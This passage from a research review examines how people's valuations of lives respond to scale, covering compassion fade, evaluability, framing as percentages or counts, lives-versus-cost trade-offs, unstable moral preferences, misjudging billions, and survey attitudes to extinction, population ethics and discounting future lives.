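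Activity rose in visual areas and in part of the prefrontal cortex when more credits were at risk. When more British lives were at risk, no region became more active and many became less active, including the right temporoparietal junction, which researchers associate with thinking about other people. For lives abroad, activity in several regions was low for one person, higher for groups of two to 500, and low again above 500, a pattern the researchers call an inverted U.

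The decline for British lives is the firmer of the two results because the researchers had planned to test for a steady rise or fall, but devised the test for an inverted U after seeing the pattern in their graphs. The inverted-U test compares the average response to the three middle sizes with that to the smallest and largest, so a weak response to single foreigners could produce a positive result even if activity never fell at the largest size. The graphs do show a fall, but a new sample would have to confirm it.

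The contrast with money could also reflect a difference between one's own affairs and other people's, rather than between money and lives. The credits belonged to the participants, who stood to lose part of their chance of a prize, but they could do nothing for the people in the headlines.

Two other findings count against a general collapse of concern. Once participants learned the outcome, three brain regions that react to other people's pain showed a difference between deaths and survival that grew with the number of people. This held for victims at home and abroad. After the scan, participants also rated headlines about larger numbers as more upsetting on average. The neural decline therefore applies to the two seconds in which people read that others were in danger, not to their reactions to the deaths.

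### Why spending rose while neural responses fell

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that the weaker neural response lowers the amount people will pay per life, while other parts of the decision keep the total rising. Their data fit this only loosely. A single person in danger abroad produced a much weaker response in several brain regions than a single person at home, yet participants gave almost as much to save the foreigner (£12,884 against £13,175). If the neural response largely determined spending, the two amounts should have differed more.

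The two tasks also differed in what participants had to do. Those acting as ministers had 12 projects to fund, so they could compare the numbers and had an obvious reason to use them. Those in the scanner read the headlines without making any decision about them, and their only task was to press a button to show whether a cross on the screen was upright or diagonal. A reader can easily picture one person trapped by a flood but not 10,812, and the scans may reflect this difference rather than how much the reader thought each outcome mattered. If so, the neural results support judgement by prototype as an account of what people picture, while the spending decisions show that people can still use the number.

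Neither result is secure, because there were only 25 participants. They were also young (27 on average) and politically unusual, since 12 said they would vote Green.

### Lives at home and abroad

Participants gave about 15 per cent more to the average British project than to the average foreign one, although the projects saved similar numbers of people. Brain scans showed that activity in the three regions that react to other people's pain differed between deaths and survival only when the victims were British. When asked to explain such a preference, participants attributed it more to the chance that events in the UK would affect them or someone they knew than to identifying with the victims.

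Hart and colleagues had found a similar preference in their experiment with 924 Americans. Participants felt more for poor mothers in the United States than for those in Kenya, and were more willing to volunteer and support policies to help the American mothers. The amount they offered to donate did not differ significantly between the two countries. The victims' country influenced these Americans more than the number of victims did.

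### Death tolls in memory and aid after disasters

Experience may affect how steeply concern rises with the number of victims. The British Academy's model, in which people compare a death toll with others they have heard of, goes back to *Distributions of observed death tolls govern sensitivity to human fatalities* by Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara (2009). They tested the model by asking people to choose between risks. Suppose 100 people will certainly die under one policy, while under another there is an even chance that 200 will die or none. Someone to whom 200 deaths seem less than twice as bad as 100 should take the gamble, so preferring such gambles is a sign of diminishing sensitivity.

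Olivola and Sagara changed these choices by varying the mix of death tolls that people saw beforehand. People were also less inclined to gamble in countries where disasters with many deaths are more common. Both results fit the model, and the first suggests that showing people the right examples could make the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 deaths seem larger.

Real disasters can attract enormous donations, which seems to contradict compassion fade. Västfjäll and colleagues cite the more than $4 billion given after Hurricane Katrina and attribute such generosity partly to news coverage full of stories about individual victims. *The number of fatalities drives disaster aid*, by Ioannis Evangelidis and Bram Van den Bergh (2013), found that donations across many disasters rose with the number of people killed but not with the number of survivors affected.

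These donors were sensitive to scale, but they responded to the death toll rather than the number of survivors, the only people food and shelter can help. A death toll may be easier to interpret than a count of people "affected", a word that covers anything from a power cut to the loss of a home. When Evangelidis and Van den Bergh described the survivors as homeless instead, people paid more attention to how many there were.

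## How the question's wording and format change the answer

A count of homeless survivors probably influenced people more than a count of those "affected" because they could tell what the first count meant. The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls this property evaluability. A number is easy to evaluate if people know the usual range well enough to say whether it is high or low. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee proposes that people who judge an option alone give more weight to what is easy to evaluate, even when something harder to evaluate matters more.

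In one of his experiments, people judged applicants for a job that required a special programming language called KY. One applicant had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 2.5 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Among people who saw only one applicant, those who saw the one with better grades were willing to pay more. People at a university know that 4.9 out of 5 is a high average, but few could say whether 70 programs is a lot. Similarly, few of the shoppers in Atlanta could have said whether 20,000 birds is a lot.

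Hsee and Jiao Zhang later argued that people's sensitivity to a quantity depends on whether they can compare options, how much they know about the quantity, and whether they have an inborn sense of it, as they do of temperature. People tend to know little about death tolls, especially large ones, and have little inborn sense of them. This may also explain why sensitivity declines at larger magnitudes. *When is more better?* (2005) attributes this decline to people relying on feeling, finding the quantity hard to evaluate and judging options separately, without assuming that each extra unit matters less to them. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* adds that feelings are better at ranking options than at measuring the distance between them, but ranking requires more than one option.

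### When less is better

Hsee asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The second set therefore had 31 intact pieces, and a buyer could throw the other nine away.

| Average offer | 24 intact pieces | 31 intact pieces, 9 broken |
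|---|---|---|
| Each set seen alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets seen together | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw one set could not tell whether 24 or 31 pieces was a good number for the price, but they could easily see that a set with broken saucers was defective. Students who saw both sets could count the extra cups. Hsee points out that nobody in the first row knowingly preferred the worse set, because only the experimenter could see that one set contained the other.

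The comparison corrected the order but didn't make the response strong. With both sets in view, 29 per cent more intact pieces raised the average offer by 8 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.3. (Six cups and a saucer may also be worth less to a buyer than seven plates.)

The same reversal occurs when people bid for real goods. Kahneman's *Maps of Bounded Rationality* describes experiments in which traders valued ten near-mint sports cards more highly than the same ten plus three in poor condition. In a follow-up with similar goods, less experienced participants who saw only one set bid an average of $4.05 for the smaller set and $1.82 for the larger one. When they saw both, they bid $2.89 and $3.32. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which preferences changed systematically between separate and joint evaluation, but most of these involved a genuine trade-off, such as a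 used dictionary with more entries but a torn cover.

### Percentages and counts

A percentage is easy to evaluate because it has a minimum and a maximum. 98 per cent is clearly close to the maximum, whereas 150 lives could be many or few. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) reports an otherwise unpublished experiment by Paul Slovic that tested whether this difference affects support for a safety measure. About 205 people, divided into five groups, read about equipment that would make an airport safer. They also read that critics thought the money would do more good elsewhere in airport safety. They then rated their support for buying the equipment from 0 to 20. One group read that it would save 150 lives, and the other four read that it would save a given percentage of 150 lives at risk.

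| Description | Lives saved | Average support | Share rating it 13 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 lives | 150 | 10.4 | 37% |
| 98% of 150 lives | 147 | 13.6 | 75% |
| 95% of 150 lives | 142.5 | 12.9 | 69% |
| 90% of 150 lives | 135 | 11.7 | 35% |
| 85% of 150 lives | 127.5 | 10.9 | 31% |

No consistent valuation of the lives saved could produce these ratings. If people give more support to measures they value more, and value depends on the number of lives, the first two rows imply that saving 147 people is better than saving 150. That rules out the straight line, both kinds of curve and a flat response. A value that falls as numbers rise could explain those two rows but not the others, where support rises steadily from 127.5 lives to 147. To fit every row, the value would have to rise until 147 lives and then fall sharply between 147 and 150.

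Only the 98 and 95 per cent groups differed significantly from the group that read "150 lives", so the two lower percentages add little evidence for the effect. The groups also had different information. "98 per cent" indicates that the equipment almost eliminates the danger, while "150 lives" doesn't indicate how many people would still be at risk. A reader could reasonably take the high percentage as a sign that the equipment works well. But the ratings would then reflect how effective the equipment sounds, and an airport that used them to choose between safety measures could save fewer people.

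The percentage groups were also sensitive to quantity. When the percentage dropped from 98 to 85, the number of lives fell by 13 per cent and average support fell by 20 per cent. Rating points have no fixed relation to lives, so this is not a true elasticity, but it shows how strongly people can react to a small difference once they understand the scale. Percentages printed in the questionnaire may have influenced answers in the same way in the study of refugee camps and water-purification planes.

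Counts can have the stronger effect when they create an alarming picture. A LessWrong essay, also called *The Affect Heuristic*, describes an experiment by Yamagishi in which people judged a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people to be more dangerous than one that is 24.14 per cent likely to be fatal. The first disease kills 12.86 per cent, about half as many. According to the essay, this is because a thousand dead bodies are more frightening to imagine than one patient who will probably survive. So neither format reliably makes people more accurate.

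This gives advocates some room to choose the numbers that suit them. Bartels (2006) describes a dispute in which a programme's opponent quotes its total cost and relative benefits, while its supporter quotes the cost per person and the absolute benefits. Burson, Larrick and Lynch, in *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other*, also found that people distinguish more sharply between options when the same quantities appear as larger numbers, such as a price per year instead of per month, and that this can reverse their preferences. If the effect extends to lives, the gap between 24 and 12 deaths a year should look wider than the gap between two and one a month.

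### Prices, ratings and choices

People can also rank the same two options differently when they answer in dollars than when they answer on a rating scale. Slovic and Amos Tversky showed this with simple gambles. One offered a 29 in 36 chance of winning $2, and the other a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. The gambles pay $1.61 and $1.75 on average.

| | Better odds, $2 prize | Worse odds, $9 prize |
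|---|---|---|
| Average price | $1.25 | $2.11 |
| Average rating, 0 to 20 | 13.2 | 7.5 |

In such pairs, the gamble with the better odds received the higher rating 80 to 90 per cent of the time but the higher price only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. The stakes can't explain the difference, because the researchers told participants that they would play whichever gamble they had rated higher, priced higher or chosen. Slovic and Tversky proposed that people give more weight to whatever translates easily into the form of the answer. A $9 prize translates easily into a price, and good odds into a high rating.

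Adding a small loss to a gamble can make it more attractive. A 29-in-36 chance of losing five cents makes the $9 gamble worse by about four cents, yet adding it raised the average rating from 9.4 to 14.9. It also affected choices. When 96 students chose between a certain $2 and one version of the gamble, 33 per cent took the gamble in its original form and 61 per cent took it with the added loss. Slovic and colleagues regard this as another case of evaluability, since the small loss gave people something to compare the $9 prize with, which made the prize look impressive.

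These experiments concern money, and the visitors to the San Francisco science museum ranked public problems in much the same order on four measures. Methods therefore seem to agree fairly well about which causes matter, but to diverge when a judgement depends on how much weight to give a particular number, which is a serious weakness for questions about scope. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, similarly concludes that people often answer with a general sense of importance that ignores how much of the good is on offer. He adds that irrelevant facts also influence their answers, such as what the good costs or whether humans or nature caused the damage.

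Person trade-offs, such as weighing injuries prevented against deaths prevented, avoid some of these problems. People can't run out of money or reach the top of a rating scale, and they have to think about numbers of people. But their answers still depend on how the question is asked. In Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' study of medical treatments, most students let the disease's death toll affect how many lives they required a treatment to save, but they ranked completed results by the number of lives saved.

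### Lives first or costs first

Finkel and Johnson (2018) developed a trade-off method for government regulations, which impose costs on a whole country and prolong the lives of unidentified people. Economists usually ask people what they would pay to reduce their own risk of death, but Finkel and Johnson asked them to weigh a national regulation's costs against the lives it would prolong. The average answer implied a value of $5.5 million to $31.5 million per life, depending on how the researchers treated extreme answers. Many US agencies used about $9 million.

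The same two researchers later tested sensitivity to scope with 600 Americans. Some said what cost would be acceptable for a regulation that would prolong 10, 100 or 1,000 lives. Others said how many lives would justify a regulation that would cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. Each person answered for all three sizes, in ascending or descending order.

In both versions, when the figure people read rose tenfold, their answers generally rose less than tenfold, though some subgroups answered in exact proportion or more steeply. As regulations grew, the value of a life implied by these answers fell when people were given the number of lives and rose when they were given the cost. The invented figures below show why, using answers that rise fivefold for every tenfold increase in the figure given.

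| Lives given | Cost accepted | Value per life | Cost given | Lives required | Value per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million | 10 | $10 million |
| 100 | $500 million | $5 million | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million | $10 billion | 250 | $40 million |

The elasticity of money with respect to lives is 0.70 on the left, so money rises more slowly than lives, and 1.43 on the right, so money rises faster. No single valuation fits both halves, because 1,000 lives can't be worth at most $2.5 billion if 250 lives are enough to justify $10 billion.

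If people valued each additional life less than the one before, they should require more than ten times as many lives to justify ten times the cost. Participants generally required less than ten times as many, which is a problem for diminishing sensitivity as a complete explanation. They seem to have adjusted their answers too little, whether the question supplied the number of lives or the cost.

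When the researchers averaged across the two versions, the value per life rose with the size of the regulation. The averaging method could produce this rise even if people don't care more about each life in a larger programme. In the table, where the two distortions are equally strong, the ordinary average also rises, from $10 million to $12.5 million to $21.25 million. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, stays at $10 million.

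### Whether comparison reveals a valuation

Joint evaluation usually makes people more sensitive to scale. One interpretation is that it helps them express what they already value. Another is that they can see what the researcher is varying and adjust their answers to avoid looking foolish.

Evidence from experienced sports card traders supports the first interpretation. When they saw only one set, they also bid less for the larger set than for the smaller one, but the difference was much smaller than among novices. Because both groups saw only one set, the experienced traders faced no more pressure to look consistent than the novices did. Their knowledge of the market moved their bids in the same direction as comparing the sets would have, which suggests that comparison gives people information they would otherwise lack.

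The regulation experiment offers similar support. The order of the questions made no detectable difference within either version. People who answered for 1,000 lives first, before seeing any other number, did not answer noticeably differently from people who had already answered for 10 and 100. If people had responded to scale mostly because they wanted to be consistent, the first answers should have been less sensitive to scale than the later ones. However, with four combinations of version and order, each group probably had only about 150 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

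Hsee's dinnerware experiment addresses the question less well than his earlier experiment with ice cream. Before the students who saw both dinnerware sets named prices, he asked which set they would pay more for, and he excluded two whose prices contradicted their answers. This almost guaranteed that the prices would match the stated preferences. He didn't ask this in the ice cream experiment, and the reversal still occurred. Students who saw one serving offered $2.26 for seven ounces in an overfilled cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in an underfilled one, while students who saw both offered $1.56 and $1.85.

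Kahneman's account supports the second interpretation, at least in part. He distinguishes "choosing by liking", in which people take the option that feels more attractive, from "choosing by rule". Bidders who notice that one set of cards includes the other apply the rule that more cards can't be worth less. The rule is sound, but it determines only the order of the bids. A bidder who adds 10 cents for the three extra cards follows it as well as one who adds $2. Joint evaluation could therefore lead people to rank outcomes correctly while the differences between the values they assign remain almost arbitrary.

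People also have to notice that the rule applies. In one experiment, people held a hand in cold water in two trials, then chose which to repeat. Most chose the longer trial, which added a period of milder pain. They knew it lasted longer, but they hadn't realised that it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

Comparison can also make a difference seem more important than it is. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people often compare options side by side but then experience only the one they chose, so they mispredict how much the difference will affect them. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who asks a critic to compare two versions of a book. The critic may recommend the better version, while readers, who will see only one, might have enjoyed the other more. This is a good reason to distrust joint evaluation when the aim is to please a consumer, but a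 much weaker one when the aim is to save lives, because the benefit to three more survivors doesn't depend on whether anyone compares the two programmes.

The few studies that have valued the same public goods both alone and together, including work by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff (1998), show that the two methods can give very different values, but not that the difference always goes the same way. In *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach*, a 1997 progress report on related research, Fischhoff wrote that his group's results did not fit several common explanations of why people give similar values to different quantities. He also found that people understood in general that a budget limits what they can give to the environment, but had trouble applying this to particular cases.

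### Asking the same question again

Even when the wording stays the same, people sometimes change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people do this when deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Researchers use such choices to build AI tools that reflect people's moral views, and they usually ask each question only once. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, changing the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repetition less obvious.

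The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Three of the six repeated pairs in the second study had a clear answer. For instance, 99 per cent of choices favoured a patient who would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years over one who would gain five years, had no dependants and had waited three. People gave their own usual answer to these pairs at least 99 per cent of the time. Opinion was divided on the other three pairs. In one example, the first patient would gain 10 years, had one dependant and had waited longer, while the second would gain 20 years and be able to work more hours but had no dependants and was obese. People departed from their usual answer to these pairs 12 to 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the one truly controversial pair in the first study.

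These percentages are shares of answers, and the share of people who changed an answer at least once was much higher. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs, and more than half changed their answer at least once on each controversial pair. An earlier study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched sides in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

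Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the controversial pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average to give an answer that departed from their usual choice, and 9 to 10 seconds to give their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues also scored the patients using the weight each person gave to years of life, dependants and other factors. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close (a correlation of 0.43). This fits the idea that people waver over close calls, but the evidence is partly circular because the researchers estimated the weights from the same people's choices, so wavering on a pair would itself tend to bring its scores closer together.

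They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often the models agreed about new pairs. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Models fitted to an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed only about 88 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's rule precisely. More than half of the disagreement would therefore have appeared even if people's preferences had been perfectly stable.

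Every pair involved one kidney for one patient, so the number of lives never varied. If the pattern carries over to choices where it does, people's answers should be very stable when they choose between saving 100 and 200 similar people, and less stable when they must weigh the extra 100 against something else, such as a lower chance of success. Leaving out the hard cases would make the answers look more reliable, but Boerstler and colleagues note that those cases reveal the most about where a person switches from one option to the other.

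### What averaging can remove

An answer to a survey can differ from the person's considered view because of random error, such as a passing mood, and because of a shared bias that the question produces in nearly everyone. For an average of n independent answers:

average answer = average considered view + shared bias + average random error

The typical size of the last term is σ ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation of the random errors and n is the number of people. If σ is $150, the term is typically about $7.50 with 400 people and 75 cents with 40,000. The shared bias doesn't change with n.

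Repeating a question works the same way for one person. If someone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time and their lapses are independent, that answer will win a majority of three attempts about 95 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who is evenly split will stay evenly split however often they answer, and may be indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues warn that the choice still matters to the two patients even if the person choosing is indifferent.

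Averaging across people can hide a minority view, and it requires a large enough sample. When people chose between the patient with one dependant and the patient who would gain 20 years, 53 per cent of all choices favoured the first. Boerstler and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about this narrow majority to unstable answers, but with only 52 people the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points even if everyone had answered consistently.

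A larger sample would not fix the airport ratings. If "98 per cent" sounds better than "150 lives" to most people, asking 40,000 of them would only make the wrong order more certain. Researchers can reduce this kind of error by changing the question, for example by showing both measures together or giving everyone both the count and the percentage. They can also combine formats with opposite biases, as the lives-first and costs-first questions seem to have, but the errors cancel only if they are about equally strong.

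A question can produce stable answers that all share the same bias. A shopper who pictures one oily bird and ignores the number of birds may offer $80 each time if asked every week for a year.

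## Judgements about billions of people, extinction and future generations

Averaging people's judgements can't correct an error that most of them share, and misunderstanding large numbers may be one such error. Someone who misjudges how much bigger a billion is than a million may also misjudge a disaster that kills a billion people, however carefully they think about it.

### A million on the way to a billion

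In 2013, Landy, Silbert and Goldin gave American adults a line with 1 thousand at the left end and 1 billion at the right, and asked them to mark where other numbers belong. A billion is a thousand millions, so on a line one metre long, 1 million belongs about a millimetre from the left end. About half the participants did well. But *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40 per cent consistently placed numbers too far to the right, for instance by putting 1 million near the middle. *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, an article in the magazine Nautilus, says that about 35 per cent treated the words "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced steps and placed numbers correctly between one step and the next.

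| Number | Correct distance along the line | If number words are evenly spaced | If every tenfold increase feels equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 50.5% | 67% |
| 500 million | 50% | 75% | 95% |

The third column describes most of the people who erred. They could tell 2 million from 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same. If they judged disasters by these positions, a billion deaths would seem only twice as bad as a million, a scope elasticity of about 0.10. Confusion about number words may therefore weaken responses to the largest disasters. It doesn't explain the answers to the bird survey in Atlanta, however, because 2,000 and 200,000 are both in the thousands and should not have confused the same people.

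The error also need not come from a fixed limit on how people sense quantity. *Knowledge on the line* (Chesney and Matthews, 2013) found that adults' number-line placements looked compressed, even over ranges they normally handle well, when the numbers were written in unfamiliar formats. The pattern of errors also depends on the task. In *The Challenge of Comprehending Very Large Numbers*, Bizer, Soroka and Gasparovic (2019) asked people how many rubbish bins would hold between 20,000 and 4 billion marbles. Participants distinguished between orders of magnitude but not between values within them, which is almost the reverse of the pattern on the number line. A line with labelled ends may help because it gives people something to compare each number with.

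Training helps as well. Guay and colleagues randomly assigned about half of a group of 52 American students to a ten-minute exercise. They told these students that a billion bacteria would fit side by side along a five-foot string and asked them to colour the length that a million would cover. The average student coloured nearly 10 per cent of the string, about a hundred times too much. The instructor then explained the true proportions. The students placed numbers on a line more accurately afterwards, and still did so eight weeks later, but so did the other students, who had watched an unrelated video, so practice with the line seems to have been enough.

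Only the exercise changed how students read political news. At the start, 30 per cent of those who made large errors on the line thought a 5 per cent budget cut would have a "large" or "huge" impact, compared with less than 10 per cent of the others. The exercise lowered students' ratings of the impact of such cuts by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while the ratings of those who saw the video hardly changed. People can evidently learn how large a billion is and apply that knowledge, although the students did not have to judge how much a billion lives matter.

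### The last fifth of humanity

Questions about extinction can use percentages instead of large numbers. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because the second war also destroys humanity's future.

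In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a similar question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. The three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They chose 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last, usually more than 80 per cent of participants, then said which step was worse. The table gives the share of this group who chose the second step, from 80 to 100 per cent.

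| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% | |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

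The low figures in the first row don't mean people are indifferent to extinction. In a separate American sample, 78 per cent called it bad, and participants on average felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7).

The majority's answer doesn't necessarily show scope insensitivity either. In a world of 8 billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second another 1.6 billion. If only these deaths count, the first step is four times as bad, as the straight line implies. The answer changes if people who would have lived later also count. Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which would make the second step more than a million times worse than the first.

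The reminder helps to show whether people had overlooked the future or had decided that it mattered less. Those who received it read that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, but not that this future would be good. The share choosing the second step doubled in both countries, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about the future at all. But they also read that humanity might recover from the smaller catastrophe, and anyone who had assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80 per cent of its people had a good reason to put most of the harm in the first step. Part of the reminder was in bold type, and some people may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

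Half of the British participants and 61 per cent of the Americans still chose the first step after the reminder, so they can hardly have overlooked the future. Some probably believe that killing people is much worse than preventing others from ever existing, and some may doubt that the future will be worth much. The last row of the table supports the second explanation, since far fewer people chose the first step when they were told that the future would be wonderful. But this version changed the outcomes that people were judging, so the answers to it don't show that the earlier answers were mistakes. It also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which is a reason to prevent extinction however many people would have lived.

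Schubert and colleagues think sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future, and they used the zebras and the sterilisation to weaken it. Both changes had clear effects in Britain, but in the United States the effect of sterilisation fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Even in the sterilisation case, where nobody died, most people in both countries chose the first step. They may have been counting everyone who would be unable to have children.

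They also suggest that more people would find extinction uniquely bad if they thought harder about it. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the second step, but the relationship was weak (an odds ratio of 1.2 in the American sample). Among people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause, 86 per cent chose the second step under the original wording. Many of them had probably met Parfit's argument before, so this result shows that the question identifies people with that commitment but doesn't show that reflection leads to it.

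### How likely extinction would have to be

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 about how much priority they would give to preventing extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median American answered 30 per cent and the median Chinese participant 40 per cent.

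These answers fit poorly with others from the same people. Of the 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, yet 71 per cent set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least 34 per cent did both. Extinction also got lower priority when people compared it with other issues. Another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Seeing two sizes of the same programme side by side usually makes people more sensitive to scope, but these issues differed in kind, and people had no common measure of how many lives each one affected.

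Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction more obvious to 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of them how likely a disaster must be to deserve top priority if it would kill everyone in a city of one million. This reduced their median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who multiplies deaths by probability, and would give top priority to a disaster that was certain to kill everyone in the city, should set a threshold for extinction of at most 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 per cent.

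The lower threshold didn't significantly change what people wanted society to do. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over current problems such as healthcare and homelessness, the average was 0.64 with the question about the city and 0.54 without it.

Another experiment taught some of its 568 American participants to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most of the trained group passed the practice trials, but their threshold and priorities were much the same as those of the untrained group. Their median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5 per cent compared with 12 per cent, so a larger share of them had a threshold above their estimate (77 per cent compared with 61 per cent).

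Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and depend little on their beliefs about probability and harm. That seems plausible, but priorities should also depend on how much good the money would do. In the first American sample, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but someone who expects a billion dollars to make almost no difference to the risk can reasonably prefer to spend it on hospitals. The studies did not measure that belief closely enough to rule out this explanation. However, it can't explain why so many people agreed that extinction should come first and then set a threshold that implied it shouldn't.

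### Worlds of happy and unhappy people

If future people count, comparing possible futures requires deciding how to combine the number of people with the quality of their lives. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with this question. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on what ordinary people think about it.

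In one experiment, 356 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and said what percentage must be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The researchers described a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with −1 and +1 barely different from neutral. The last column below shows the percentage that follows from adding up everyone's welfare, if "mild" means 1 point from neutral and "extreme" means 100.

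| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required by adding up welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

Caviola and colleagues emphasise that people required a majority to be happy in every version. This could mean that they give suffering more weight than happiness, but no single weight fits the last two rows. Suffering would have to count for about a twentieth as much as an equal amount of happiness to explain the 82 per cent required in the third row, and about 160 times as much to explain the fourth. Participants seem to have paid much more attention to how many people were happy than to how happy they were. The exact weights depend on what they took "mild" to mean,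 but no single weight fits under a less extreme reading either, such as 10 against 90.

Other experiments by Caviola and colleagues varied the size of the population. Participants thought that adding happy people made the world better and adding unhappy people made it worse, so they did not treat the creation of new people as morally neutral. They preferred populations with higher total welfare, but also those with higher average welfare. The second preference led them to approve of adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. For example, if ten people each have a welfare of −90 and an eleventh is added at −70, the average rises from −90 to about −88, although the total falls from −900 to −970.

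People who judge a population only by its average welfare are completely insensitive to its size, because doubling the number of people at every level of welfare leaves the average unchanged. Some writers have defended this as a moral view, so it isn't necessarily a failure to notice the numbers. However, when Caviola and colleagues prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the better total became stronger, so their focus on averages was at least partly a first reaction.

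An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, described by Caviola and colleagues, shows that the response to population size also depends on how good the lives are. People compared a population of 10 billion with one of "many more". If everyone had an excellent life, 46 per cent judged the larger population better, but only 35 per cent did if everyone had a good life. If the lives were bad, 69 per cent preferred the smaller population. Some participants mentioned overpopulation, which suggests that they were thinking about crowding and scarce resources even though the question fixed the quality of life.

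David Reinstein summarised two reviews of the work by Caviola and colleagues for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. He called the work "a strong start" but wanted more studies before drawing confident conclusions about what people in general believe.

### Lives saved in the future

People may also give less weight to a life because of when someone saves it. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked more than 3,000 American households to choose between two pollution programmes of equal cost. In a typical question, one programme would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers varied the numbers and the delay, then estimated how many future lives the median person considered equal to one life today. They converted this into a yearly discount rate, using the formula:

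future lives equal to one life today = e^(discount rate × years)

| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The median person's discount rate fell as the delay grew. At a constant 16.8 per cent a year, a life today would be worth about 20 million lives in a century, not 44. *Individuals' Rates of Time Preference for Life-Saving Programs in Developing Countries* also found that people in six countries in Africa, Eastern Europe and Asia did not discount lives at a constant rate.

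Different households were asked about different numbers of lives, and support for the future programme rose as it saved more lives relative to the present one. But 47 per cent still preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 a century from now. About 10 per cent chose the future programme even when it saved fewer people.

Respondents' reasons suggest that the discount rates measure more than how much they value future people. In the survey with delays of 25 and 50 years, 31 per cent of those who always chose the present said technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. Both groups may have valued future lives as highly as present ones but doubted that the programme would make as much difference as the question stated. Another 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which is closer to a real preference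 for the present.

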